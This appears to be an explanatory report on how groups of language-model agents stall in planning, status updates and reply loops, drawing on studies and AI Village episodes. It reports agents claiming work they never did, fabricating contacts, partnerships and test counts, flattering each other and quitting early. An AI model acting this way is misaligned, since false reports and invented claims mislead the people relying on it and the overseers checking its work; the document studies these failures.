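# Planning and discussion crowding out action in groups of language-model agents

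## How a group of agents can talk without acting

A language-model agent is a large language model that software runs in a loop so that the model can take actions and see their results. Companies and researchers now set several agents to work on one goal, such as writing a program or running an online shop. These groups sometimes fill their time with plans, status updates, records and replies to one another without making progress on the task. Different observers blame the training that turns a language model into a chat assistant, the software around the model, the lack of anyone responsible for the next step, or the weakness of the models themselves. All four explanations depend on how an agent runs and what it uses up by sending a message.

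### One agent

A language model by itself produces only text. The *harness*, the software around the model, turns some of that text into action. It gives the model a prompt containing the instructions, the goal and descriptions of the available tools, which are functions the harness can run for the model. The programmer Simon Willison gives the example of a prompt with instructions for the model to write a short tagged request naming a city whenever it needs the weather. The harness extracts this request from the model's output, runs the weather function and returns the result to the model. The request is a *tool call*, and editing a file or sending an email works the same way.

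Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, write the cycle down formally. The agent has a history h, which at the start contains only the task. At step t the model chooses an action a(t) on the basis of h(t), the environment returns an observation o(t), and the harness adds the pair to the end of the history:

h(t+1) = h(t) ⊕ (a(t), o(t))

The model then chooses its next step based on the longer history. When the history becomes longer than the model can read at once, the harness has to shorten it. Messages from other agents take up the same limited space as test results and error reports.

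The loop ends when the model writes a reply that contains no tool call. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, an account of the company's coding agent, calls everything from the user's input to that final reply a *turn*, however many tool calls it includes. After the turn, the agent does not run at all until a *trigger*, such as an incoming message or a timer, makes the harness start it again. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a chatbot that promises a reminder for tomorrow will not run tomorrow unless the user writes again or the software includes a scheduler. Most harnesses also set an *action budget*, a limit on the steps, tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) or hours that an agent may use.

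### Several agents

A developer who builds a group of agents decides how they can write to each other and what starts each one running. In the "agent teams" feature of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, agents share a task list, claim work from it and write to one another directly. Agents in the AI Village, a long-running public experiment, communicate through a group chat, email and shared documents, according to Kozobarich, in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*. In *CooperBench*, by Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026), two coding agents worked on separate copies of the same program, connected only by a message tool that placed text in the partner's next prompt. Some harnesses run all the agents in rounds. Others start an agent whenever it receives a message, so two agents can keep each other running just by replying.

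Sending a message is a tool call, and it usually counts toward the same limit as the work. Khatua and colleagues capped each agent at 100 actions, including both messages and file operations. An agent that uses 20 of those actions for messages, about the highest share they measured, has 80 left for reading, editing and testing.

Experiments differ in what an agent uses up by sending a message. In the simulations of *Discovery-Probability Graph Planning for Embodied Agents in Tasks with Hidden Cooperation Requirements* (2026), an agent that sends a message cannot begin a new physical action in that step, though its partner can. The paper still measures messages in seconds, according to their length, on the ground that counting a full action step would overstate the time a short message takes. Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, let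 each agent write one free-text reply per round, with any actions tagged inside it. An agent can therefore talk and act in the same round, and talking uses tokens instead of steps. Message shares from different experiments are hard to compare without knowing what each budget counts.

### Four forms of stall

A *stall* is a period in which the group stays active but takes no task action that advances the goal. A *task action* is a tool call that changes the work product or the world outside the group's own messages, plans and notes. Emailing a supplier to order stock is a task action, while emailing a fellow agent about the order is a message. If the group has to deliver code, saving a code file is a task action, but saving a plan for the code is not.

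A group of agents can stall by continually adding to its plan. Each addition looks sensible compared with the one before it, but each delays the start of the work. Kozobarich recounts an experiment by the political scientist Andy Hall, whose agents had to write a constitution to guide their policy recommendations. The text grew from 200 words to nearly 10,000, and the agents spent more time debating procedure than making policy.

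Agents can also talk without acting by writing status updates and records that nobody uses. In one run by Mieczkowski and colleagues, an agent in a team of four sent the same notice for 13 rounds in a row, saying that it was blocked on one subtask, that its other code was written, and that it was standing by. The first notice may have been useful to the agent's teammates, but the next 12 added nothing.

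In a *reply loop*, each message triggers another and none leads to a task action. For example, one agent confirms a decision, a second thanks it, and the first acknowledges the thanks. Unread updates can pile up in any harness, but reply loops can occur only in harnesses that run an agent when a message arrives.

The last way agents can talk without acting is to promise or report work that never happens. Tang and colleagues distinguish three cases, all visible within a single turn. An agent may promise something that none of its tools can do. It may promise something feasible but not make the necessary tool call, as when it agrees to set a reminder but never calls the scheduler. Or it may report an action as finished without having made a tool call to do it. Their study concerns assistants talking to users, but in a group the damage can spread because other agents build on the claim. Khatua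 and colleagues describe an agent that promised to insert a check at particular lines of a program and later reported that it had done so. The merged program did not contain the check, and the agent's partner, working on a separate copy, had no way to see whether it had been added.

A group can make progress even when one of its agents is idle. In another of the runs by Mieczkowski and colleagues, 45% of the replies were wasted, many of them from an agent that had nothing to do and was congratulating a teammate called Dev1. The wasted replies used up tokens, but Dev1 was still finishing one subtask after another.

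A group can also fail to make progress without talking. An agent may submit the same rejected form fifty times, or keep applying an edit that fails the same test. Talk has not crowded out action here, because the agent is using its task tools and getting the same result each time. Some of these cases are programming faults. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, searched 6,549 repositories of agent code and confirmed 68 faults, in 47 projects, that let an agent repeat model calls, tool calls or handoffs with no effective limit. One program would keep running web searches for as long as the model's output requested them. A cap on repetitions ends that kind of loop but does not get a planning group to start work.

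### Why talk is not in itself a fault

Some tasks require agents to talk. In *When Agents Coordinate*, Destefanis and Aste (2026) divided the specification of a small program into four parts and distributed them so that no agent in a team held the whole. In teams of eight, four agents received no part, and those four sent 62% of the messages. Destefanis and Aste's explanation is that an agent with no part has to ask the others for everything, which can look like idle talk.

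Other talk prevents wasted work. Mieczkowski and colleagues saw three agents claim the same subtask in the first round and do it differently, with one rounding numbers to two decimal places and another to three. If the agents had agreed beforehand who would do it, at least two of them would not have needed to. Agents sometimes make such agreements unprompted. The teams in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) post to a shared forum, and some began claiming pieces of work before starting them. On one task, once a single agent began doing this, 88% of its teammates followed.

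Early plans are also associated with fewer conflicts. In CooperBench, the two agents' changes conflicted in 29.4% of runs with a plan among the first messages and 51.5% of runs without one. Khatua and colleagues did not randomly assign agents to plan early, so some of the gap may reflect easier pairings, though they found it in seven of eight bands of task difficulty. Changes that merge without conflict can still fail their tests, so fewer conflicts do not necessarily mean more completed tasks.

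### What to measure

The easiest figure to collect is the share of tool calls spent on messages, but it depends heavily on which messages one counts. Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, studied agents that ran competing vending-machine businesses in a simulation. Communication made up 18.3% of the agents' tool calls when emails to suppliers were included, much of it ordinary business, and 2.3% when only emails to rival agents were counted.

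The time to the first task action, measured in steps or minutes, can show when a group keeps extending its plan. But creating an empty file counts as an action, so a group can score well without making progress. The longest gap between task actions that advance the goal is less distorted by such trivial actions. Mieczkowski and colleagues use a related measure, the number of *idle rounds*, in which agents communicate but complete no part of the task.

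Measuring the share of promises that agents keep requires a record that the agents do not write themselves. Li and colleagues used the simulator's log to check 525 promises to send money or goods to another agent. The senders kept 31.5% of the 467 promises made in ordinary emails and 56.9% of the 58 made in emails that also contained falsehoods, manipulation, threats or price-fixing. These agents were rivals, so the percentages do not apply to teams with a common goal, but the method can be used for them too.

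The share of documents that agents later reuse shows whether a group is keeping a working record or just an archive. Destefanis and Aste log each file write and read as a separate timed event. Such a log can be used to count the documents that another agent opened after the author saved them, though an agent may open a document without using it. In TerraLingua, a simulated world that Kozobarich describes, information lasted when agents read, changed and recombined what others had written, and documents that later agents left alone did little for the group's memory. Well-used records can replace much of the talk between agents. When Destefanis and Aste required teams of eight to coordinate through shared files, the teams produced about 42% fewer tokens on the task with the divided specification. On a second task, where the agents already passed their work along in files, the same rule raised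 token output by about 10%. *Improving the Efficiency of Language Agent Teams with Adaptive Task Graphs* (2026) reports fewer messages, fewer tokens and higher accuracy when agents maintain a shared map of subtasks and their dependencies.

Result per unit of budget is the measure closest to what the task's owner cares about. Kim and colleagues compute successes per 1,000 tokens and a *coordination efficiency*, E = S / (T/T₁), where S is the group's success rate, T is the number of turns it takes and T₁ is the number a single agent takes. In a made-up example, a group that succeeds on 60% of tasks in three times as many turns as a single agent scores 0.2, while a single agent that succeeds on 50% scores 0.5. Such measures are reliable only if the test of success is reliable. Mieczkowski and colleagues counted a subtask as done when an agent declared it done, and under that rule a false report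 raises the score.

### An invented example

Suppose four agents have 100 steps each, 400 in all, and every step is either a message or a task action. If the group spends 20% of its steps on messages, it has 320 left for task actions, compared with 120 if it spends 70%.

If the job is instead to correct 300 product pages at one edit per page, the message share determines whether a group can finish. The quieter group can finish with 20 steps to spare. The talkative group can correct at most 120 pages, and would need 1,000 steps to correct all 300 at the same rate of talk.

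A group that talks more can still correct more pages. Suppose three groups of agents each have 100 pages to correct. The quietest group never settles who takes which pages, so its agents overwrite one another, and after 320 edits only 80 pages are right. The second group sends 280 messages and agrees on page ranges and a common format. It corrects all 100 pages and uses its last 20 edits for repairs. The third group also sends 280 messages but uses its other 120 steps to revise a shared plan, so it corrects no pages.

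| Invented group | Messages | Other steps | Pages corrected (of 100) | Pages per 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little talk, no division of work | 80 | 320 edits | 80 | 20 |
| Much talk, clear division of work | 280 | 120 edits | 100 | 25 |
| Much talk, growing plan | 280 | 120 plan revisions | 0 | 0 |

Only the third group has stalled, but it has the same message share as the group that finished. Time to the first task action distinguishes the two, because the third group never takes one. The group that finished still sent more messages than it needed. If it had settled the division of work in 40 messages, it would have finished in 160 steps.

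In real experiments too, the amount a group talks can be a poor guide to its results. Kim and colleagues gave single agents and groups equal total budgets on Plancraft, a Minecraft planning test, and every kind of group did worse than a single agent. Groups whose members never wrote to each other did worst, 70% below the single agent. Groups whose members wrote both to a coordinator and to their peers, the arrangement with the most coordination overhead in the study, did 39% worse than the single agent.

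## What long-running groups of agents have done

Much of the evidence that groups of agents stall outside the laboratory comes from the AI Village. AI Digest, a research initiative that tracks new AI capabilities, has run the village in public since April 2025. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo had suggested giving 100 agents a computer and a goal each and streaming the results. AI Digest started with four agents that shared one goal and ran for two hours a day. Binksmith reports in *How the AI Village works* that the agents were running for four hours each weekday by June 2026. Kozobarich, an outside observer of the project, later counted 27 agents running eight hours a day.

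### How the Village runs

Each agent has its own computer with internet access, as well as the group chat, email and shared documents. The organisers set a new goal every few weeks. According to Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, 19 models worked on 16 goals between April and December 2025. The goals ranged from raising money for charity to reducing global poverty. Between some goals, the agents get a holiday and do what they like.

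Each session starts with a prompt that includes recent chat, some history of the agent's computer use and its memory file. The agent then takes one action at a time, such as a click, a scroll or a chat message, so a message uses up as much of the session as a click. After 40 actions, the agent has to decide what to add to its memory file. When the file grows too long, the agent summarises it and continues from the summary, which keeps its conclusions but often loses its doubts and reasoning.

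The organisers mostly leave the agents alone. According to the AI Village blog, they send an opening message and perhaps one to four steering messages in a 20-hour week. They step in when the software breaks or the agents misunderstand their setup, but they often let the agents drift from the goal to see how far they will go. A stall in the Village can therefore last much longer than it would under a manager who wanted the work done. Until the summer of 2025, members of the public could also write in the chat, where they helped the agents about as much as they distracted them.

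Tekofsky describes the Village's events as existence proofs, meaning that they show a behaviour can happen, but another run might go quite differently. Each model has one instance with one memory, so observers can't tell whether a behaviour is typical of the model or a result of that instance's history. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, noted several interface errors in its memory and then mistook its next misclick for another bug, which a fresh copy might not have done. The organisers have rerun a few goals under changed conditions, including with one agent working alone, but the main record has no control group.

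The blog posts also probably overrepresent strange episodes, which are more interesting to read about than an agent steadily doing its share of the work. The first 30 days produced 60 hours of footage on each of five channels, far more than anyone would watch, so the organisers used software to summarise it and looked for patterns in the summaries. Reports on Project Vend, Anthropic's experiment with an agent-run shop, and HurumoAI, a start-up staffed by agents, probably have the same bias. Tekofsky's team did make a systematic count of deliberate deception. It searched 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning and found 64 cases in which an agent expressed an intention to fabricate something and then did so. Tekofsky gives no such count for the hours that agents spent on plans and records. Outsiders could now attempt one, because the organisers have released more than a year of data, and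 AI Digest offers grants of $1,000 to $6,000 for studying it.

### Documents before work

The agents' first goal, in April 2025, was to choose a charity and raise as much money as possible. According to Tekofsky's *Season 1 Recap*, they often spent much of their time writing documents, progress trackers and "insight reports", and the organisers eventually had to urge them to do something else. More than one agent tracked the same donations. GPT-4.1 wrote many documents that nobody used and incorrect reports on what the other agents were doing, and the organisers ended up prompting it to go to sleep.

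Meanwhile Claude 3.7 Sonnet set up the donation page, opened a Twitter account, sent a press release and answered questions from the public. It raised most of the group's $1,984. Of that total, $1,481 went to Helen Keller International and $503 to the Malaria Consortium. So the group made progress even though several of its members were stalled for long stretches.

That July the organisers asked the agents to design a benchmark for pursuing open-ended goals and to test themselves on it. According to AI Digest's timeline, the agents wrote benchmark documents for two weeks, until the organisers told them to start testing. Designing the benchmark required some of this writing, but the agents showed no sign of starting the tests on their own.

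The timeline overstates what Claude Opus 4 did next. According to the timeline, Opus 4 raced through more than 50 benchmark tests, but Tekofsky lists that figure among the agents' exaggerations because Opus 4 had completed only a fraction of them. Another Claude model wrote the timeline's summary, which carries a notice that it may contain inaccuracies, and evidently believed Opus 4's claim.

In September the agents held a week of debates in the group chat. They began writing elaborate preparation documents for these too, although they could do everything they needed to in the chat. None of the agents pointed out that the documents were unnecessary. On the second day, according to another page of AI Digest's timeline, an organiser told them to stop using their computers for this and go back to debating.

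### The Global Data Mosaic

The Village's best-known case of runaway planning began when the organisers gave the agents a tool for asking people to carry out tasks in the physical world and encouraged them to brainstorm uses for it. Claude Opus 4 suggested a worldwide artwork large enough to see from a satellite. Gemini 2.5 Pro scaled this down to a scavenger hunt, which was feasible.

From then on, in Kozobarich's account, the plan only grew. The agents praised each other's suggestions as "brilliant" and "exceptionally well-conceived", and each added another. The scavenger hunt acquired:

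- time capsules buried around the world, with a QR code at every location
- a story passed from continent to continent
- environmental sensors and surveys of civic infrastructure
- difficulty levels that depended on how many people took part in a region
- a launch that would follow the sun across 24 time zones

In five minutes, OpenAI's o3 started a flowchart for handling the data and planned an analytics dashboard, three linked datasets and an email fallback for failed submissions.

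A scavenger hunt needs locations, a list of locations seems to need metadata, and metadata leads to the idea of a dashboard. Kozobarich blames the accumulation of such steps. But after Gemini's first correction, no agent in this account removed anything or asked whether they could still build the whole thing.

Five minutes of overblown ideas in a brainstorm would do little harm if the agents then chose one and built it, and these agents did build something. According to AI Digest's timeline, they spent a three-day holiday in August 2025 on a Global Data Mosaic that collected environmental data and photographs from the public. They lost two full days because o3 had made an online form that only o3 could open. After a human visitor found the correct link, agents using one version of the Firefox browser could not type in the form. Kozobarich says the project collapsed under its own weight, but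 the smaller version was held up for most of the three days by a broken link, which better planning would not have repaired.

### Eight emails in 26 days

In May 2025 the agents set out to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. Work began quickly. GPT-4.1 wrote the whole story in the chat, Claude 3.7 Sonnet turned it into slides, and Gemini made pictures. The agent o3 was responsible for finding a venue in the San Francisco Bay Area and invented a budget for it.

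AI Village's *The Story of the World’s First AI-Organized Event* reports that over the next 26 days o3 wrote to one venue, Sonnet to three, and Claude Opus 4, which joined a week into the goal, to four. The agents ran for two hours a day, so they sent these eight emails in at most 52 hours of running time. Sonnet negotiated with one venue before learning that it cost $7,500, and the agents had no money.

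The agents turned to free venues and wrote to the Oakland public library. When the library didn't reply, Opus decided that someone should phone, but the agents had no ready way to call. A visitor in the chat offered to call for them, then pointed out that they could book online. The agents started booking, but they also tried to open accounts with Zoom, TextNow, Google Voice and Twilio in case they needed to call other venues later. Gemini was still trying to get into TextNow after the group had stopped looking for a venue.

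By day 20 the organisers had asked the agents to stop searching and pick a park, so the search was probably shorter than the period over which the blog counts the emails. Eight emails is still very few. o3 immediately chose Dolores Park in San Francisco, and Sonnet made a sign-up form and began to advertise the event.

Then o3 referred to a mailing list of 93 people, which did not exist. It told Sonnet to look the list up, and Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name. All four agents searched for the missing contacts for four days, while several people in the chat told them repeatedly that there had never been any. Opus tried to reconstruct the list from its own mailbox and came up with the addresses of the other agents and the helpdesk. Tekofsky estimates that each agent lost more than eight hours. None of the searching, writing and reporting could have brought anyone to the park.

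The event took place on June 18, 2025, with 23 people. Sonnet had recruited a volunteer host through Twitter, and the audience voted on how the story should continue. The AI Village blog attributes much of the delay to things o3 made up and suggests that one of the Claude models would have handled the venue search better. That explanation seems right but incomplete. The agents moved quickly on the story, and again once they had a location, but got stuck on the venue search because o3 believed the group had resources that it did not have. They sent few of the emails that mattered for finding a venue, but we can't conclude from the low count that talk displaced this work, since the same agents were also making slides, pictures and social media posts.

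### The fundraiser for Doctors Without Borders

For the project's first anniversary, in April 2026, the organisers had newer models raise money again, this time for Doctors Without Borders (MSF). The agents worried that people would not trust a campaign run by AI. They adopted the motto "Verify the rails, not the custodians", meaning that donors should check the payment links and public receipts instead of trusting the agents. Kozobarich reports that the agents then put more effort into building and promoting these checks than into reaching potential donors.

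Early in the campaign, the checks were already far more elaborate than the donations warranted. In an early update on the Effective Altruism Forum, Gemini 3.1 Pro (bot) (2026) announced that the campaign had raised $115 from three supporters. The same post offered a "state packet", a file that let other software read the campaign's verified total.

However, the agents were not allowed to send people unsolicited messages, the most obvious way to find donors. In 2025, Claude agents promoting a website for checking eligibility for benefits, and later a game, had tried to send about 300 emails. Most contained invented claims about partnerships or the number of users, and only a few dozen went to addresses that existed. That winter, some recipients took the agents' unrequested thank-you notes for spam. Tekofsky writes that the organisers introduced the rule in response. Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) called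 it a "strict rule" in *$320 Raised for MSF! An Update from the AI Village*.

Partway through the campaign, the organisers added a tool that let agents request permission to contact someone. A bug lost all of the first day's requests. The organisers fixed it the next day, but approvals stayed slow, according to AI Digest's *#rest Collaboration Showcase*, a machine-written summary of the period. The agents were also reluctant to open social media accounts.

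The agents made a 29-page campaign site, two videos, a quiz about MSF and a memory game about medical supplies, and they wrote guides to getting an employer to match a donation. Tekofsky (2026) reports in *More capable AI, less money raised* that most of their promotion went to other AI agents. On ClawPrint, a small blogging platform for agents, 187,270 of the 187,460 comments came from Claude Opus. These comments are hard to classify in any measure of stalling. Each would count as a task action because it changed something outside the group's own chat, but other agents were very unlikely to give money.

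The campaign raised $510 from 17 donors, about a quarter of the first year's total. The donation page, *AI Village Turns 1*, by the account claude.opus.46.model, had set a target of $5,000. Tekofsky attributes the shortfall to three changes: fewer people were watching, the public could no longer write in the chat, and an AI fundraiser had lost its novelty. Spectators had been the main donors in the first year. The shortfall should therefore not be blamed on too much verification.

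The rules explain why the agents did not write to strangers, but not why agents with three donors built a file for software to read. Kozobarich argues that even within the rules, the agents acted as if a lack of proof was holding back donations. Kozobarich gives no tally of hours, so "more effort" is one careful observer's impression. The agents could also change course when someone told them what was missing. GPT-5.4 had assumed it could not open a YouTube channel, but opened one after a supporter said it could. The same supporter suggested a game, and the agents built one.

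Agents still did busy work. GPT-5.4 repeatedly searched the Village's history to monitor it. After the campaign ended, it changed "are raising money" to "raised money" on dozens of pages. In a separate chat room, where other agents were playing a role-playing game, GPT-5 announced for more than eight consecutive days that it was about to complete a step that required two files. In its summary, AI Digest presented the files' eventual appearance as a triumph but acknowledged that nobody was sure the achievement was real.

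### Guides and histories that no one reads

The agents write a lot for their successors: onboarding guides, lists of lessons learned, handoff notes, histories of the Village, and even poems. Kozobarich finds that they rarely go back to any of it. They do not point new agents to the onboarding guides, and they rediscover lessons they already wrote down. The organisers gave them a way to search the Village's history, but the group still did not make regular use of the archive.

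The collection keeps growing. AI Digest's list of projects includes a guide to how the Village works, a machine-readable timeline, a visual timeline for people, a dashboard of contributions, a map of who has worked with whom, a directory of all the agents' websites and one agent's "knowledge preservation project" drawn from 293 days in the Village.

The way the harness builds prompts partly explains the neglect. An agent starts each session with its own memory file and the recent chat in its prompt, but it sees a guide in a shared folder only if it remembers that the guide exists and uses actions to open it. Writing a guide needs no such reminder, because the agent already has the idea and the means to write it. Kozobarich does not count how often agents open these documents, so the claim that no one reads them is best read as "hardly anyone, as far as an observer could see".

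Some of the records that agents do reuse are false. After Heifer International, a charity, turned down the benefits website with a polite and probably automatic reply, the agents filed the reply as evidence that their product was useful. They noted in memory that all future outreach should mention it. By the end of the campaign, they were telling people that Heifer's teams used the site to check more than 100 million possible beneficiaries. Unlike the unread guides, this record was in the agents' memory and so appeared in every later prompt.

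Producing such material can also take effort away from basic work, and the evidence for this comes from something closer to an experiment. In one condition of the TerraLingua simulation, the researchers encouraged agents to be more creative. Kozobarich reports that the agents made more written artifacts for a while but put less effort into finding their way around and gathering resources, and their society became less stable. However, the researchers had asked for the extra artifacts, whereas nobody had asked for most of the guides in the Village.

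### Hall's constitution experiment

Stanford GSB's *A ‘Radical’ Lab Races to Study AI’s Impact on Democracy* describes how Andy Hall, who has a lab at Stanford, had agents write a constitution, a task in which discussion was a legitimate part of the work. The text became "unwieldy" and hard to read as it grew, and the agents kept debating procedure even though they had incentives to make substantive policy.

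The agents also noticed the problem. In one passage quoted by Kozobarich, they warned that "we must be vigilant against becoming bogged down in process", but then went on elaborating the process. Describing a stall evidently does not end it, since a warning is itself another message and, in this case, may have become another clause in the text.

Kozobarich's account omits the number of agents, the models, the exact incentives and how many times Hall ran the experiment. Without these details, the result is only a second anecdotal example of the pattern seen in the Village, in a different setting and with a different goal. It makes the pattern harder to attribute to one piece of software, but it can't be used to estimate how often agents writing a constitution would end up this way.

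*Internal vs. External*, a controlled study of a related question, compares rules that agents settle by deliberation with rules that an outside optimisation process finds, across 180 simulation runs. The optimised rules did significantly better in settings that called for collective action, but neither method helped agents who traded in pairs. The advantage also depended on the incentives. In one game, players paid into a common pool, and the software multiplied the pool before sharing it out. When the researchers set the multiplier to 0.75, so that every contribution destroyed value, the optimised constitution still forced players to contribute and did worst of all. The study is evidence about whether agents' debates produce good rules. Hall's experiment, despite its missing details, is more relevant to how much working time the debates take up.

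### What the agents finished, and when they stopped

The Village's agents have completed a fair amount of work. Besides the two fundraisers and the event in the park, they sold about $200 of their own merchandise in the summer of 2025, and Claude Opus 4 made a profit of $126. They built the benefits website and a daily puzzle game, and organised a park clean-up. Claude Opus 4.5 gained 98 newsletter subscribers in one week. Tekofsky adds that people who followed the Village were often the customers and audience, which makes these results easier to achieve than they would be for an unknown group of agents. Tekofsky finds that the models of late 2025 kept to their tasks longer than those of the spring.

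Some of the work the agents finished lacked an essential part. For a study of how an AI's personality affects trust, they spent two weeks on elaborate design and recruitment, and recruited 39 of the 126 people they needed. They then discovered that they had never built in the different conditions the study was meant to compare.

Agents in the Village also stop working too early. GPT-4o paused itself day after day in the first fundraiser. The organisers never worked out why, and they replaced it on the twelfth day. Kimi K2.6 joined the MSF campaign in its last days, posted on message boards for agents, and then just waited. Kozobarich has seen agents declare a task complete without checking the quality of the result, and has seen other agents follow when one announced that it was wrapping up for the day.

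Kozobarich traces both the excess activity and the early stopping to agents having no reliable sign that the work is done. Claude Opus 4.6 explained its own case differently, writing that stopping is "the hardest skill for an agent" and that its architecture rewards activity. This explanation is suggestive, but a model has no privileged view of how its training shaped it, and agents with similar tools and time left in the day sometimes did nothing.

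During a run of short sessions full of technical faults, Claude Sonnet 4.5 promised several times that this time it would make progress, and then quit 80 minutes before the end of the day. The organisers eventually added an automatic nudge, a message the software sends to an idle agent, and Sonnet needed several of them before it started working again.

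## The view that chat training rewards talk

Companies train models to hold conversations before putting them to work as agents, and on one view, groups stall because the models keep conversing. This view can explain idleness as well as chatter, since a chatbot should wait when it has no message and reply when it has one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted like a chatbot in the Village when it stopped until someone wrote to it, and so does an agent that answers every message with praise and a new suggestion.

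### How a text predictor becomes an assistant

A language model is first trained to predict text. The result, called a base model, may continue a question with more questions instead of an answer. *Chat training* turns it into an assistant. In *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), the model learns to imitate example dialogues in which an assistant replies well to a user. In preference training, people (or a model standing in for them) compare two replies to the same prompt and choose the better one.

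Developers can use these choices to train a reward model, a program that takes a prompt x and a reply y and returns a score r(x, y). Replies that people tend to choose get higher scores. The developer then adjusts the chat model to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The first term is the average score of the model's replies. In the second, π is the model being trained and π₀ is the starting model, usually the one produced by SFT. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π's reply probabilities have moved from π₀'s, and β sets how strongly that movement is penalised. Without this penalty, the model can drift into strange text that scores well. Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the model directly on the comparisons, a method called direct preference optimisation (DPO). Meta used SFT, a reward model and DPO for its Llama 3.1 models, according to *Worldviews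 in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026).

The objective has an exact solution, in which the probability of a reply is proportional to

π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

A mild preference can therefore turn into a strong habit. Suppose that the starting model ends 10% of its replies with an offer of further help, that such replies score one point higher than others, and that β is 0.5. The odds of an offer rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4, and the trained model ends 45% of its replies with one. If the starting model almost never gives a certain reply, only a very large reward will make it common. Saying nothing is one such reply, because in the example dialogues an answer follows nearly every user message.

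Both x and y are text, and the formula doesn't include the state of the world. Suppose a user asks an assistant to email twelve suppliers, and it replies that it has written to all of them. A rater who reads only the reply will give it the same score whether the assistant sent twelve emails or none. A rater who can also see the tool calls might notice that emails weren't sent, and developers now include tool calls in chat training. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), the SFT examples for the Instruct version of Olmo 3, an openly released model, include some. The argument is therefore strongest for models trained only on dialogue.

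In *task training*, the reward depends on the result. A model repairing a program is rewarded when the tests pass and gets nothing for a plan. The last stage of Olmo 3's training comes close to this. It rewards answers that can be checked automatically, on about 105,000 prompts, and has no KL penalty, so the objective doesn't keep the model near its chat habits. But it doesn't discourage those habits when they don't affect the result. A model that solves the problem and then offers further help gets the same reward as one that just solves it.

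### The habits to expect

If chat training causes stalls, agents should answer every message, including those that need no answer. *MARG* (2024) describes an early example in a system where a leader agent and several workers reviewed scientific papers. Often, when the task was complete, the leader thanked the workers, the workers told the leader it was welcome, and the leader thanked them for their responses. The developers had to add a check for duplicate messages to break what they called a "loop of unending pleasantries".

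On this view, agents can also be expected to agree with each other and add ideas. People tend to prefer replies that agree with them, and a reply that agrees and contributes an idea looks more helpful than one that only agrees. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, review research on *sycophancy*, the tendency to flatter or agree with whoever is speaking. Researchers generally trace it to preference training, although it also appears in models trained with feedback based on written principles. The Global Data Mosaic grew as agents agreed with each other and added ideas.

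Copies of one model may also agree because they write similar answers. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) finds that after SFT, a model's repeated answers to the same prompt read like paraphrases of one another. Preference training and later reinforcement learning made them only slightly more alike. An agent that reads a plan written by its copy may be reading roughly what it would have written itself, so it has little to object to. SFT could create this similarity or expose one already present in the base model.

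Assistants also have a habit of offering a plan and handing back the turn. With a human user this is often considerate, since the user can correct the plan before the assistant spends much time or compute on it. But a reply without a tool call ends the turn, and in a group of agents there may be no person to approve the plan. Instead, another agent reads it and suggests an improvement.

Finally, the view predicts that agents will announce work that they do not do. "I'll update the file now" reads like progress, and if a training dialogue ends there, nobody finds out whether the file changed.

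### When another agent takes the user's place

This view assumes that a model treats a fellow agent much as it treats a user, which the format of its input makes likely. A chat model reads a history divided into roles, usually *system* for the developer's instructions, *user* for the person and *assistant* for the model's own replies. A colleague's message fits none of these roles, but the harness has to assign it one. MARG's harness inserted messages as system text, under a heading with the sender's name. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.3-Codex* explains that the company's coding harness puts even a file of project instructions into a message with the user role. During chat training the model learned to treat system and user text as something to satisfy, so it may treat a colleague's passing remark as a request.

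When two assistants talk, each is the assistant in its own history and something like a user in the other's, so both offer help that neither needs. *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, an informal study from the MATS research programme, connected two copies of a model, gave them an opening prompt and let them talk for 30 turns. Two copies of GPT-5.2, asked to discuss climbing, began by asking about each other's level so that they could tailor their advice. In another run they drew up a "Growth Contract", revised it to version 3.1 and asked each other for the job details they needed to fill it in. Neither copy had a job, but one eventually answered "engineering" and proposed projects to suit.

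Copies of another model turned a big question into a governance framework and then kept refining its procedures, much as Hall's agents did with their constitution. A commenter on *models have some pretty funny attractor states* tried the same setup with GPT-4o. The copies exchanged long, numbered plans for "stakeholder engagement", each ending with an invitation to ask for more. None of these copies had tools, so they could not have carried out a plan. Their conversations show that runaway planning can occur without a difficult task, a faulty tool or a confusing division of labour.

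Developers have tried giving one agent the user's role. In CAMEL, a 2023 framework, one agent plays a user who gives instructions and another plays an assistant who returns solutions. The agents sometimes swapped roles, and *Under the Surface* (2024) describes a way to detect this. It also notes that messages outside the expected format often contained apologies or unhelpful praise. In the MATS study, researchers also had one copy of a model play a human user. Two copies of Grok began with a spreadsheet problem and ended up shouting about fantasy football, while two copies of Claude exchanged hearts and goodbyes. The lack of a user is therefore probably not the whole cause, although a model playing a user has still been trained as an assistant.

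### The manager who chatted all night

The best-known case comes from the second phase of an experiment, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), in which an agent called Claudius ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. Claudius had lost money in the first phase, partly by giving discounts too freely, so Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs gave it a manager, Seymour Cash, built on the same Claude model. Cash set sales targets, and Claudius had to report to it in a shared chat channel. Andon cofounder Lukas Petersson says in *Reality*, a Latent Space podcast interview, that his company prompted Cash very strongly to put profit first.

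Staff sometimes woke to find that the two agents, Cash and Claudius, had been chatting all night about "eternal transcendence". In one exchange, Cash announced an "ultimate final achievement" after 12 hours and 47 minutes. Claudius called this the pinnacle of achievement and replied with its own "ultimate final" confirmation and a list of metrics, including 27 notes documenting the journey. The agents agreed with each other and added to what had been said, as chat-trained models would be expected to do.

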